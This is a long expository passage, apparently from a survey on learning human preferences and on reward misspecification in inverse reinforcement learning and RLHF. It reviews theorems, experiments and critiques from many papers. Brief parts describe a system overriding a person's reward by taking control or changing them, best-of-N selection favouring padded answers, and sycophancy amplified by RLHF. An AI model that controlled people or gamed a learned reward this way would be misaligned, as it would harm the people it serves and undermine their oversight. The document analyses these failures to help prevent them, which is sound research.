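Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing ingredients *normative assumptions*. These are assumptions about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and no observation can supply them. They compare their result to David Hume's point that no set of facts about what is implies what ought to be. Yet people infer each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions of this kind.

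Armstrong complains in *Learning human preferences* (2020) that readers take the theorem either as irrelevant or as proof that nobody can know anything. He describes two possibilities for how many labelled examples a learner needs. In the optimistic one, it needs only a few, such as that a particular case of anchoring is a bias, that people are at least weakly rational, and that they often overlook actions they have never seen. With these, the learner could begin to make sense of psychology papers, novels and encyclopedias, which are full of information about what people want and the errors they make. Without them, it could only treat these texts as more human behaviour to predict.

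In the pessimistic case, biases and preferences overlap too much for a few examples to separate them. Armstrong has argued that anchoring is formally very close to a taste. One person pays more for chocolate because of its flavour and another because of a number they have just seen, and in both cases the circumstances predictably change what the person will pay. Anchoring may resemble a taste more than it resembles racial bias or hindsight bias. A learner that generalises from a few labels would then make large mistakes in cases the labels don't cover, and so would a more intelligent learner, because the examples don't determine the answer.

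Looking inside the person might help to distinguish between reward functions that fit the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confident manner that he has the better hand. These opposite reward functions lead to the same action, but through different programs. One predicts the winner from the cards and calls if Alice is likely to win, while the other predicts the winner from Bob's behaviour and calls if she is likely to lose. An observer with access to the program could tell which it was, provided that the variable labelled "cards" really stands for the cards. With a brain, somebody has to establish what each part stands for, which again requires assumptions.

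Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's essay, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. When the two differ, at least one must be biased. For example, people discount the future more steeply in their choices than in their stated preferences. Comparing actions with approval may reduce the number of labels a learner needs, but it can't remove the need for them, because approval has its own biases (the previous section described several) and a mismatch doesn't show which one is biased.

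### The "easy" problem

Paul Christiano had reached much the same difficulty from a practical direction in 2015. He used the name *easy goal inference problem* for the case described earlier, in which the learner has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of the person's behaviour. He called it easy because real systems have far less of both.

A table of what a person would do in every situation only lets an AI system imitate that person. To do better, the system also needs a model of the person's errors, so Christiano calls that model "the main affair" rather than a correction to add at the end. Standard training can't produce it, because training rewards accurate prediction, and a model can predict decisions accurately without identifying which parts of them were good.

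Christiano also doubts that anyone will write the error model by hand. Existing error models mostly add noise to a rational agent, whereas human decisions come from many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. A principled answer to "what is the brain optimising?" might well be "reproductive success", which isn't the answer anyone is looking for. Progress in cognitive science might solve the problem, but he thinks it is more likely to show that the question was badly defined.

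This argument applies to ambitious uses, such as designing a city or running a company, and not to driving from one place to another. The theorem has the same limits in practice. It shows that a designer must assume something, but a sensible assumption is easy to make for a driver.

### Learning the planner with a neural network

Shah and colleagues tested what a learner could infer from a few modest assumptions. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. The learner can then use many tasks to learn one planner, but the theorem still applies, because someone who always maximises $R$ behaves the same as someone who always minimises $-R$. They therefore added one of two further assumptions and built an algorithm for each.

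The first algorithm assumes the learner is told what the person wants in some tasks. A neural network takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. Training adjusts the network until its policies match the person's on the tasks with known rewards. The software then freezes the network and, on each remaining task, adjusts the reward function until the network's output matches what the person did. Reddy and colleagues followed the same order to learn people's beliefs about how a spacecraft moves.

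The second algorithm has no known rewards and instead assumes that the person is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate a simulated perfect planner on random maps, then uses the network to infer an initial set of reward functions. Next, it adjusts the network and the reward functions together to fit the person's behaviour. Starting from a perfect planner keeps the algorithm from reaching the reversed solution.

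The tests used 12 simulated people on 14-by-14 grids. Six made no random errors: one was optimal, two discounted hyperbolically (a naive and a sophisticated planner), one was short-sighted, one was overconfident and one was underconfident. The other six were the same people with random errors added. Each algorithm received 8,000 of a person's policies, and the first algorithm was told the rewards for 7,000 of them. The score is the reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum.

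| What the learner does | People without random errors | People with random errors | All 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assumes perfect choices | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Assumes Boltzmann errors | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Learns the planner and the rewards together | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Assumes perfect choices, with exact planning instead of a network | 96% | 48% | 72% |

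On average, learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions. But much of the gain comes from learning how noisy the person is, which a designer could also do by fitting β. When people made no random errors, learning did no better than assuming they were perfect. The clearest evidence that the network learned a systematic bias comes from the noisy hyperbolic discounters, on whom the first algorithm scored about 99% and the Boltzmann assumption about 76%.

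Shah and colleagues were less positive about their own results, concluding that the loss from using a network as a planner "dwarfed" the benefit of learning the bias. They based this on an optimal person, for whom exact planning scored 98% and the two learning algorithms scored 87% and 89%. Over all 12 people, the learning algorithms did better, because exact planning did terribly with several of the noisy ones. But exact planning had the wrong model of noise, and the researchers didn't test it with a Boltzmann assumption, which would be the fairest comparison. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a learned planner is better than a good simple one.

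The second algorithm relied heavily on the added assumption. When it skipped the first stage and didn't start from a perfect planner, its score fell from 86% to 3%.

These experiments used small simulated worlds and far more data than anyone could collect from a real person. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that using one planner for every task is also a strong assumption, since people use different rules of thumb in different domains. They recommended a middle ground between learning biases flexibly and assuming known human ones.

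*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) generalises that middle ground. It describes a planner by parameters such as the reward function, the discount factor, beliefs about the world and the penalty for departing from a default choice. The designer assumes values for some of these and the learner fits the rest, much as knowing the value of each step revealed the walker's belief about falling.

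Unlike most work on reward inference, they aim to describe how a clinician decides, for example how flexible or optimistic one clinician is compared with another. They keep the parameters few and readable so that other people can check them. They also allow for biased belief updates after new evidence, which most earlier methods rule out. The inferred planning budgets described earlier follow the same pattern, with the type of search fixed and the amount learned. None of these methods can test the fixed part using behaviour alone, because a different fixed part would usually change the fitted values and fit the behaviour equally well.

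### Models trained on psychology experiments

Another approach trains a network to predict what people do, without separating what they want from the errors they make. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) summarises an early success, in which Peterson and colleagues (2021) trained a deep network on people's answers to about 13,000 choices between risky options. The network captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed. It recovered the S-shaped value curve of prospect theory from the data, and showed that the value people give an outcome depends on the context in ways that no theory had formalised.

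*Centaur*, which Binz and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, extends the idea to psychology in general. They further trained Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments on gambling, memory, learning and other subjects. Each person's session is written out as text, with the instructions, what the person saw, what they chose and what happened, and the model learns to predict the choices. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than models that psychologists had designed for the particular tasks, and it also worked on some tasks outside its training data.

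Much of this doesn't require the large model. Oh and Gobet trained 14 smaller models on the same data, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters. Their copy of Centaur gave people's choices a geometric mean probability of 59% over 38 tasks. Eight of the smaller models, the smallest with 0.6 billion parameters, got between 58% and 60%. The best language model without this training got 52%. The narrow range suggests that these models are near the limit of what anyone could predict in those tasks, and that the rest of people's behaviour is noise.

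The results were quite different on 18 experiments of kinds that weren't in the training data. The same eight models ranged from 36% to 45%, and larger ones were clearly better. Only three of the 14 beat the best model without the extra training, which got 42%. So a designer who wants to predict a new kind of judgement can't assume that training on old experiments will help.

### What the critics dispute

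Two groups found that Centaur kept much of its accuracy when they removed the instructions or left only the person's past choices, which suggested that it was continuing a pattern without using information about the task. Each group had examined only four experiments. Oh and Gobet repeated the test on 27, using their own models. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over guessing, but they did worse than guessing when vague placeholders replaced what people saw and the results they got. The order of past trials also affected their predictions in a task where each question depended on the last answer, but not in one where order carries no information. This suggests that these models, at least, do more than continue a pattern in past choices.

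In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) make a second criticism, that Centaur contains no account of how people think. Better predictions would not answer this objection. No serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, or people to remember long lists better than short ones. A network like Centaur could learn either pattern if the data contained it, so we learn little about minds from its success with human data. Orr and colleagues cite tests of this sort by Bowers and colleagues (2025), who also criticise the model. Orr and colleagues also say that nobody has given the text versions of the experiments to human participants, so the people and the model have not done quite the same tasks.

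The same group went further in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026). In their view, Centaur performs the same task 160 times, which is to read the beginning of a story about someone in an experiment and predict how it continues.

Binz and colleagues called Centaur a unified model of human cognition in an early draft, but Orr and colleagues note that the published paper puts this much more cautiously. The Centaur team's later work suggests a more modest use. Researchers can take a readable model of one task and revise it until it predicts nearly as well as Centaur, as Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026) explain in *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*. Oh and Gobet similarly recommend using networks like Centaur to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable at all. The gap between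 that estimate and a theory's accuracy then shows how much the theory is missing.

### Why prediction doesn't separate wants from errors

A perfect version of Centaur would be Christiano's lookup table, or Armstrong and Mindermann's policy $\pi$, which their arguments already assume the learner has. For a system that learns from feedback, this matters more than the dispute over whether Centaur is a theory of the mind.

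Shah and colleagues also measured how well each method predicted a person's actions on new maps with the same rewards. For the optimal person, the version that skipped the perfect-planner stage predicted best, with 72% of actions right, but it recovered a reward function worth only 3% of the maximum. The full second algorithm got 64% of actions right and recovered a reward function worth 89% of the maximum. (Several actions are often equally good in these grids, so no method could score very high on prediction.) Someone who chose between the two by testing predictions would have picked the one with the much worse reward function.

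A good predictor can still be useful to a designer who supplies the missing assumption some other way. Many psychology experiments reward participants with points, so researchers have a fair idea of what people were trying to achieve. These experiments therefore have known rewards, like the tasks Shah and colleagues gave their first algorithm, and a planner learned from them might carry over to tasks with unknown rewards. This depends on participants caring about the points, and on people judging chatbot answers the same way they gamble for small sums, which is doubtful given how poorly the smaller models transferred.

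There is little evidence about judgements closer to AI feedback. Lehmen and colleagues tested Centaur on nine earlier studies of how programmers understand code. In most, people worked out a program's output or looked for errors, but two included ratings of how readable code was, one with 12,100 ratings from 121 people. Across the nine studies, Centaur's predictions matched people's answers more closely than the original Llama model's did, and relied more on the task and less on earlier answers. This is some reason to expect such models to predict how annotators rate code. But the studies didn't include comparisons of AI outputs, and a predicted readability score, like a real one, doesn't show whether the rater was right.

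An ordinary chatbot may also be a worse stand-in for annotators than the raw language model it was built from. Oh and Gobet cite 2026 work by Binz and colleagues, who found that training a raw model to be an assistant makes it match human behaviour less closely, across several model families and sizes.

### Error or value

Behavioural data can't settle what counts as an error, so someone has to decide, and classifying more behaviour as error gives the system reason to correct more of it. Armstrong and Mindermann define a system as *overriding* a person's reward function when it puts the person in a situation where their behaviour scores badly on that reward function. If the system's model already treats the person as irrational, the system can usually raise the score by taking control. On this view, a walker who loses 4 points a day through habit would be better off if the system steered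 them to the short route or changed them into someone who takes it.

A walker who has mixed up two paths has clearly made a mistake and would want to be corrected. It is harder to tell whether the walker who takes the long route from habit is making a mistake, because they may like the routine. Someone who refuses a good bet because losses hurt more than gains please may be making a mistake about money, or may be right about how they will feel. Asking people helps only up to a point, because their answers can be as unstable as the ratings in the previous section, and most people are partly unaware of their own biases.

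One practical way to tell a mistake from a preference is to ask whether the person would still endorse the choice after learning the relevant facts and having time to think. This test gives sensible answers in many cases, but it rests on the normative assumption that a person's reflective judgment should count for more than their impulses. Evans and colleagues made the same assumption when they interpreted a visit to the doughnut shop as a lapse.

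Others think that finding people's true preferences beneath their errors is the wrong goal. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and three colleagues, argues that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, and that a single reward function can't represent values that have no common scale. It also argues that people can be rational without maximising any such function. If so, departing from one isn't automatically an error. The paper proposes judging an AI system by standards suited to its role, such as those for a good general assistant. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards.

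That would mean the designer doesn't have to decide what each walker really wants. A guide could follow an agreed rule, such as mentioning the shorter route once and then respecting the answer. But the guide would still have to interpret the answer, and the people negotiating the rule would need some evidence of whether it helps walkers.

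## Judging how accurate the model must be

No feedback model will be exactly right, so designers need to know whether a mostly accurate one leads to a mostly accurate reward function. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that if it does, mis-specification may be manageable, but if a slight error in the model can cause a large error in the reward, the problem may be practically insurmountable. Some theorems support the first possibility and others the second. Which ones apply depends on how the designer measures error and which reward functions the system may consider.

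### Three scales for one mistake

Suppose a system assumes β = 0.25 and the walker is on safe ground. If each step is worth -1, the model predicts that the walker will take the long route 27% of the time, but this walker takes it 36% of the time. One measure of the error is the KL divergence between the predicted and actual behaviour, which is small here, at 0.02.

Another measure compares the reward functions. To fit the 36%, the system infers that a step is worth -0.58 instead of -1, an error of 0.42.

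A third measure is how much reward the person loses if a system acts on the inferred values. Here the loss is zero, because both values favour the short route. But if the only goal in a new place is 15 steps away, the system calculates that the trip is worth 10 - 8.6 = 1.4 and makes it, even though its true value is -5.

Comparing reward numbers can mislead. Multiplying every reward by 100 changes no decisions, while step values of -0.01 and +0.01 are almost equal but favour opposite routes. Predictive accuracy can also mislead. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example where a reward looks predictive in training, but optimising it lowers the share of outputs that people would accept.

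The loss in a new setting matters most, but nobody can bound it without knowing something about the setting. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) point out in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that some environment will always amplify a small disagreement between two reward functions. They therefore measure the squared distance between the parameters of the true and inferred reward functions, and study how it depends on the KL divergence between real and predicted behaviour.

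### A tiny error in the worst place

The first answer is discouraging. Suppose the walker can keep any distance between 0 and 1 metre from the cliff edge, and a system has to infer whether the walker likes being near the edge. The system observes one walk, at 0.9 metres, and infers that the walker prefers to keep away.

In fact the walker likes the edge. But people who like the edge are 1,000 times as likely as the model predicts to walk in one particular strip, a millionth of a metre wide, and the observed walk fell inside it. A system that modelled this quirk would treat the walk as strong evidence of liking the edge. The system that leaves it out concludes the opposite, even though its model is nearly right. The walker enters the strip on at most about one walk in 1,000, so the KL divergence is below 0.01, and a narrower strip would make it smaller still.

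Hong and colleagues prove that this construction works for any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations. It puts a tiny strip around every action in the data and makes the person favour those strips only under one reward function, chosen to be far from the one the system will infer. The divergence stays below any chosen limit in every situation. The squared error is at least a quarter of the largest squared distance between any two candidates. (The paper says half, but the inferred value may lie in the middle of the range, and then no candidate is that far away.)

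This case is unlikely in practice, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. The person's quirks would have to coincide with the actions that the system happened to record, and a few more walks would probably fall outside the strip. Still, the theorem rules out any guarantee that relies on a small KL divergence alone.

### When the damage is proportionate

Their second answer adds a condition and gets a much better result:

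$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2\right] \;\leq\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\big)\right]$$

Here $\theta^*$ and $\tilde\theta$ are the parameters of the true and inferred reward functions, $\pi^*$ and $\tilde\pi$ are the person's real and assumed policies, and the average on the right is over the situations the person actually encounters. The bound is proportional to the average divergence. If c = 0.5 and the average divergence is 0.02, the expected squared error is at most 0.08, so the typical error is at most about 0.28.

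The condition is *strong log-concavity*, which means that as the reward numbers vary, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards by at least c everywhere. So c measures how sharply behaviour differs between similar reward functions.

With unlimited data, the bound has a short derivation. Let $L(\theta)$ be the average negative log-probability that the assumed model gives to the person's actions. It curves upwards by at least c and is lowest at $\tilde\theta$, so

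$$\frac{c}{2}\lVert\theta^* - \tilde\theta\rVert^2 \;\leq\; L(\theta^*) - L(\tilde\theta)$$

The right-hand side equals the divergence between real and predicted behaviour at $\theta^*$ minus the same divergence at $\tilde\theta$. A divergence is never negative, so the right-hand side can't exceed the first divergence, and rearranging gives the bound. This derivation requires only the assumed model to be log-concave, and a designer can inspect that model. Hong and colleagues also require the person's real behaviour to be log-concave. They also assume that the true reward function is exactly the best fit to the data under the true model, so their bound leaves out the error from having too little data.

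For the walker with β = 0.25, the curvature is p(1 - p), where p is the chance that the walker takes the long route. If step values can range from -2 to 2, c is 0.105. If they can range from -5 to 5, c falls to 0.0066 and the bound becomes 16 times looser, because near-certain choices give little information about how strong a preference is.

The walker who wrongly feared a fall took the long route 84% of the time, when the model predicted 27%. That is a divergence of 0.71. With c = 0.105, the bound allows an error of up to 3.7 in the value of a step, and the actual error was 2.65. The theorem holds in this case, but the inferred value still has the wrong sign. **Proportionate damage is only small if the model is close to begin with.**

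Log-concavity can also fail in ordinary tasks. It requires, roughly, that once an action becomes less appealing as some reward grows, it never becomes more appealing again. Hong and colleagues give a 3-by-3 grid in which going up is best when the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. If someone goes up, the reward could therefore be low or high, and a slight change in behaviour could move the best-fitting estimate from one to the other.

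### Bounds too loose to use

To apply the theorem, a designer needs to know the divergence, which depends on biases that are hard to observe. Hong and colleagues therefore bound the divergence by the size of the bias. For someone whose discount factor is γ* when the system assumes $\tilde\gamma$,

$$\text{average divergence} \;\leq\; \frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,\lvert\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*\rvert$$

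where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward in absolute value. With 5 actions, a maximum reward of 1 and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.90, the bound is 10 × 0.05 / (0.05 × 0.10) = 100.

That bound is uninformative, because in this setting the assumed model never gives an action a probability below about $e^{-42}$, so the divergence can't exceed 42 whatever the person does. The bound for false beliefs about the dynamics is just as loose. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, it allows a divergence of 80 when the person misjudges the chance of a slip by one percentage point. Both bounds, like the earlier one for annotators who misjudge the agent's skill, contain factors of 1/(1 - γ), which grow without limit as γ approaches 1 and the future matters more. The bounds show that the divergence goes to zero as the bias does, but not how small the bias has to be.

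### Simulated players and ten real ones

Experiments give a better idea of how much damage a wrong model of the person does. In Hong and colleagues' grid worlds, a simulated person had to avoid lava and could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. Each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. The learner had to infer the value of the goal, and assumed that the person understood the task but made random errors. The person actually either underestimated the chance of a wrong move or discounted the future too steeply.

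In all three layouts, small divergences led to small errors in the inferred value, and the error grew less than proportionally with the divergence. False beliefs caused larger errors in one layout than in the others, but they also changed behaviour more there. The divergence was therefore a better guide to the error than the size of the bias.

The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game described earlier, where the learner had to infer where the landing pad was. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the thrusters push, and others had not finished learning to fly.

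For the test with real people, the researchers collected play from 10 people and trained one network to imitate their combined play. They treated this imitation as the true human policy. The players had generally failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner's model started as a near-perfect pilot, and the researchers blended in more and more of the imitation. As the model got closer to the human policy, the inferred landing position became more accurate. There was no sign that a small error in the model caused a very large error in the position.

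This is encouraging, but the tests were easy. Each had a single unknown number, so a mistake could only make the answer too high or too low. The blended models also moved straight towards the right answer, whereas a designer who improves a real model may correct one bias and leave another that the first had been cancelling out.

### Models that tolerate almost no error

Skalse and Abate (2023) set a higher standard in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They count an inferred reward function as correct only if it has the same best policies as the true one or, more strictly, if it ranks all policies in the same order. They also give the system the person's entire policy, so any failure comes from the assumed model, not from a lack of data.

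A system that assumes people always choose perfectly tolerates no mis-specification. If the walker takes the long route on one walk in ten, the system has to infer that the two routes are equally good, and therefore that extra steps don't matter to the walker.

Boltzmann rationality does much better. It correctly identifies the best policies as long as the person's most likely action in every situation is the best one and every action has some chance of being chosen. The walker who takes the long route 36% of the time instead of 27% meets this condition, so the system correctly infers that the short route is best. The guarantee covers only the setting where the system observed the person, which is why the same inference went wrong with a goal 15 steps away. The walker who fears a safe cliff path doesn't meet the condition, because their most likely route is the wrong one.

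The Boltzmann model can have any error in β and still recover the full ranking of policies, because a wrong β only rescales the rewards, but it can't be wrong about anything else. Ghosal and colleagues found that too high a β does harm, which is consistent with this result because they studied small amounts of data and people with other biases.

The tolerance also depends on the system inferring all the rewards together. Suppose the designer fixes the reward for reaching the goal at 10, so the system infers only the reward for each step, and it assumes β = 1 for someone whose β is 0.25. It will then infer a reward of -0.25 per step instead of -1, and wrongly calculate that a 30-step walk to the goal is worthwhile.

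Neither model tolerates any error in the discount factor or the dynamics. In 2023, Skalse and Abate presumed that nearly correct values for these would give nearly correct policies, but left the question for later work. Their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found no such guarantee.

Judging how accurate the model must be requires a graded measure of error, such as the *STARC distance* between two reward functions. It is computed by removing the parts of each reward function that never affect how it ranks policies, scaling what is left to length 1, and halving the distance between the results. Two reward functions at distance 0 rank all policies identically, and two at distance 1 rank them in reverse. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.71 apart, and one that scores all policies equally is 0.5 away from any that doesn't. A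 small distance guarantees that pursuing one reward function loses only a small share of the most that could be lost under the other. If the distance is large, some policy change that looks like an improvement under one would do serious damage under the other.

Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, makes a guarantee below 0.5 impossible. Suppose one of two paths passes through a hut, and the person gets an extra 900 points for entering the hut and loses 1,000 for leaving it one step later. With γ = 0.90 these rewards cancel, because 900 - 0.90 × 1,000 = 0, so a system that assumes 0.90 can't detect whether the person's reward function includes them. But if the true discount factor is 0.95, they are worth 900 - 950 = -50, which outweighs the 10 points for reaching the goal. The system might infer a reward function under which avoiding the hut matters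 more than anything else. With larger rewards, the same thing happens when the assumed discount factor is 0.90 and the true one is 0.901.

A similar argument applies to dynamics. Suppose the reward for falling off the cliff path rises by 9,000 and the reward for crossing it safely drops by 1,000. If the chance of a fall is 10%, the path's average reward doesn't change. If the chance is 11%, the average rises by 100.

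These results cover every model whose predictions stay the same under such cancelling changes. Perfect choice, Boltzmann rationality and its common variant, maximum causal entropy, are all covered, as are probably most other models that anyone would propose.

Another theorem covers small errors of any kind. Some small error in behaviour can completely reverse the inferred ranking if predicted behaviour changes gradually as the reward function changes. For example, with β = 0.25, a walker whose steps are worth -0.01 takes the long route 49.75% of the time, and one whose steps are worth +0.01 takes it 50.25% of the time. Excluding very small reward functions doesn't help, because a reward function can be large and still consist almost entirely of parts that cancel, like the payments at the hut.

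### Why both sets of results hold

Hong and colleagues find that a small error in the discount factor does limited damage, while Skalse and Abate find that it can do almost unlimited damage. The main difference is in the reward functions they allow.

Hong and colleagues consider reward functions with a fixed set of adjustable numbers, and assume that exactly one setting fits the data best. In their grid worlds, the only adjustable number was the value of the goal, so the system could not wrongly infer a reward at a hut. For a walker with γ = 0.90 who is 8 steps from the goal, the goal's 10 points are worth 4.3 now. Suppose a system learns that figure but assumes the wrong γ. If it assumes 0.95, it infers that the goal is worth 6.5 points, and if it assumes 0.91, it infers 9.2. The error shrinks as the assumed γ approaches 0.90.

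Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, and a single bad pair is enough to defeat a guarantee. They accept that restricting the reward functions can remove the problem. For example, if only one transition in the environment carries any reward, an error in the discount factor no longer matters for finding the best policies. But the true reward function has to be one of those the designer allows, so ruling out rewards at the hut is safe only if the person doesn't care about the hut.

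The two groups of researchers also measure error differently. For steps worth -0.01 and +0.01, the squared error is a negligible 0.0004, but the STARC distance is 1, the maximum. Both measures are reasonable, because taking the wrong route loses this walker only 0.04 points, but that is the most they could lose in this choice.

Skalse and Abate criticise the earlier paper on both counts, and add that it leaves log-concavity mostly unexamined. Their criticism is fair for a system that learns a reward function from scratch, because many reward functions will usually fit equally well. Hong and colleagues' assumptions are more realistic for a robot weighing a few known features, such as speed and distance from people. Skalse and Abate's results also don't show that a real algorithm would choose the bizarre reward functions in these examples. An algorithm that prefers small rewards would avoid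 a reward function that gives 900 points at a hut door, but anyone who relies on this should state that they are assuming such a preference.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more optimistic result. It proves that if some reward function close to the true one explains a person's behaviour, what the system learns transfers to new dynamics about as well as that nearby reward function does. But the proof assumes that the reward function is close to the true one, which is what a designer would want to establish. In the example of the frightened walker, a step value of +1.65 explains the behaviour perfectly but isn't close to the true value of -1.

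### Comparisons of AI outputs

Treating votes on complete answers as single steps removes part of this problem, because no discount factor or dynamics are involved. The problem remains for the choice rule, which is usually the Bradley-Terry model.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) gives a baseline for when that model is true. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, and the system picks the best-fitting reward function from $N$ candidates that include the true one. Let $d_i$ be the true difference in score between the two answers in comparison $i$, and $\hat d_i$ the fitted difference. Then with probability at least 1 - δ,

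$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat d_i - d_i)^2 \;\leq\; 4e^2 \log\frac{N}{\delta}$$

(The paper has 2e instead of 4e² because its proof squares the errors but fails to square the slope of the logistic curve.) The right-hand side doesn't grow with the number of comparisons, so the average error falls. With a million candidates and 95% confidence, the typical error in a difference is at most 0.22 after 10,000 comparisons and 0.022 after a million.

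If Bradley-Terry is false, extra votes can't remove all of the error, as Pukdee and colleagues found, but its size has a limit. The short derivation above also applies here, because the logistic rule is log-concave in the difference between two scores, with c about 0.2 in this range. With unlimited votes, the average squared error in the differences is therefore at most about 10 times the KL divergence between people's real votes and the votes that the rule would predict from the true scores. (This assumes that the true scores are among the candidates, and that any weighted average of two candidates is a candidate too.)

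Suppose people split 60-40 on pairs where the rule predicts an even split, perhaps because one answer is longer. The divergence is again 0.02, and the fitted difference is wrong by 0.41, on a scale where no true difference exceeds 1.

An average over the compared pairs can also hide a reversal. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four answers in two groups. When people compare answers from different groups, their votes favour one group overall, but the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives that group the lower average score.

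Feedback is often reliable on most prompts and wrong on a few. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) studies this case with a limited number of questions and identifies three quantities that determine the difficulty: how common the bad prompts are, how biased the feedback on them is, and how much the right decision matters there. In the extreme case, votes on the bad prompts contain no information about which of two opposite reward functions is true. If those prompts make up 5% of the total and a wrong decision on one loses 0.4 points, the system must lose an average of at least 0.01 points per prompt under one of the two reward functions. That loss may be acceptable for matters of style but not for medical questions.

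### A claim that any departure is ruinous

*The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis (Guo, 2026), makes a much stronger claim about ranking $n$ items whose scores differ by at least Δ. If Bradley-Terry is exactly true, the number of comparisons needed grows like $n \log n / \Delta^2$. Guo claims that if people's choice probabilities depart from the model by any amount $m$, however small, the number jumps to about $n^2 / m^2$.

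The setting is far from ordinary RLHF. The pairs are uniformly random, and an adversary chooses the departures to do as much harm as possible. Each item also has a separate score, whereas a reward model generalises from one answer to similar ones.

The proof doesn't work either, because its information argument shows that at least $\log n / (4m^2)$ comparisons are necessary, and the next step treats this as $n^2/m^2$. For 500 items and a departure of 0.1, the first expression is about 155 and the second is 25 million. The claimed formula also makes the task easier as the model gets worse, since a departure of 0.01 would require 100 times as many comparisons as a departure of 0.1. That can't be right for a worst case, because an adversary who may depart by 0.1 can always depart by less.

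Guo's simulations are more interesting than the theorem. With 100 items, a departure of 0.01 raised the number of comparisons needed from 1,847 to 15,329, and with 500 items, from 19,412 to 387,241. A complete ranking may well need many more comparisons when the choice rule is false, but a designer shouldn't rely on the claimed formula to decide how much data to collect.

### Which errors are tolerable

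| Error in the feedback model | Is it tolerable? | Assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong β | Yes, for any size of error | The person really is Boltzmann-rational, data are unlimited, and the system infers all rewards on one scale |
| Wrong chances of each mistake, with the best action still the most likely | Yes for finding the best policy, no for ranking the others | Boltzmann model, unlimited data, no change of environment |
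| Any departure from perfect choice, if the system assumes perfect choice | No | Any reward function is possible |
| Slightly wrong discount factor or dynamics | No guarantee | Any reward function is possible |
| Slightly wrong discount factor or dynamics | Yes, with damage that shrinks as the error does | A few adjustable rewards that include the true ones, and a log-concave model |
| Small average error in predicted behaviour | Yes, in proportion to the KL divergence | A log-concave model and one best-fitting reward function |
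| Small error placed exactly where the data fall | No | Continuous actions and no log-concavity |
| Votes that depart slightly from Bradley-Terry | Yes on average over the compared pairs, but more votes won't remove the error | Bounded scores, with the true ones among the candidates |
| Feedback that is uninformative on a few prompts | Only if little depends on those prompts | No other source of information about them |

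## What training does with misread feedback

The bounds in the previous section describe error on the behaviour people showed or the answers they compared. Training then moves a system towards the outputs that the learned reward scores highest, which may be rare in the data. A mistake in scoring them can therefore determine what the trained system does, even if it barely changes the average error.

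### Choosing the best of many answers

Suppose 49% of a model's answers are short and good, worth 1 point each. Another 49% are short and poor, worth 0, and the remaining 2% are long and padded, also worth 0. The reward model scores short answers correctly but gives padded ones 1.5 points for their length. Its scores are too high by only 0.03 points on average, and it scores the better answer higher in 96% of pairs where one answer is worth more than the other.

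One way to use a reward model is *best-of-N*, in which the language model writes N answers and the software returns the one with the highest score.

| Answers to choose from | Chance of returning a padded answer | Chance of returning a good answer | Average learned score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 49% | 0.52 |
| 4 | 8% | 86% | 0.98 |
| 16 | 28% | 72% | 1.14 |
| 64 | 73% | 27% | 1.36 |
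| 256 | 99% | 1% | 1.50 |

Choosing from a few answers helps a lot because it removes the poor ones. Adding more answers after that mostly gives padded ones more chances to be chosen, while the learned score keeps rising.

More data would help if the 1.5 points came from chance in a small sample of votes. Chance typically shifts the fitted gap between padded and good answers by about 0.2 points with 100 votes and about 0.02 with 10,000, so this kind of error averages out. But if annotators as a group favour length, more votes only make the estimate of the undeserved bonus more precise.

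Random errors in the labels can also leave a systematic error in the trained network. Wu trained reward models on a public dataset after swapping some of its labels at random. With half of them swapped, the labels contained no information, but the model's scores still tended to rise with answer length (a correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the original labels). When this model picked the best of up to 64 answers, its scores for the chosen answers rose with each increase in the number of answers, but a model trained on the original labels scored them no higher than random ones. The second model is an imperfect check, since it shares any bias in the original data.

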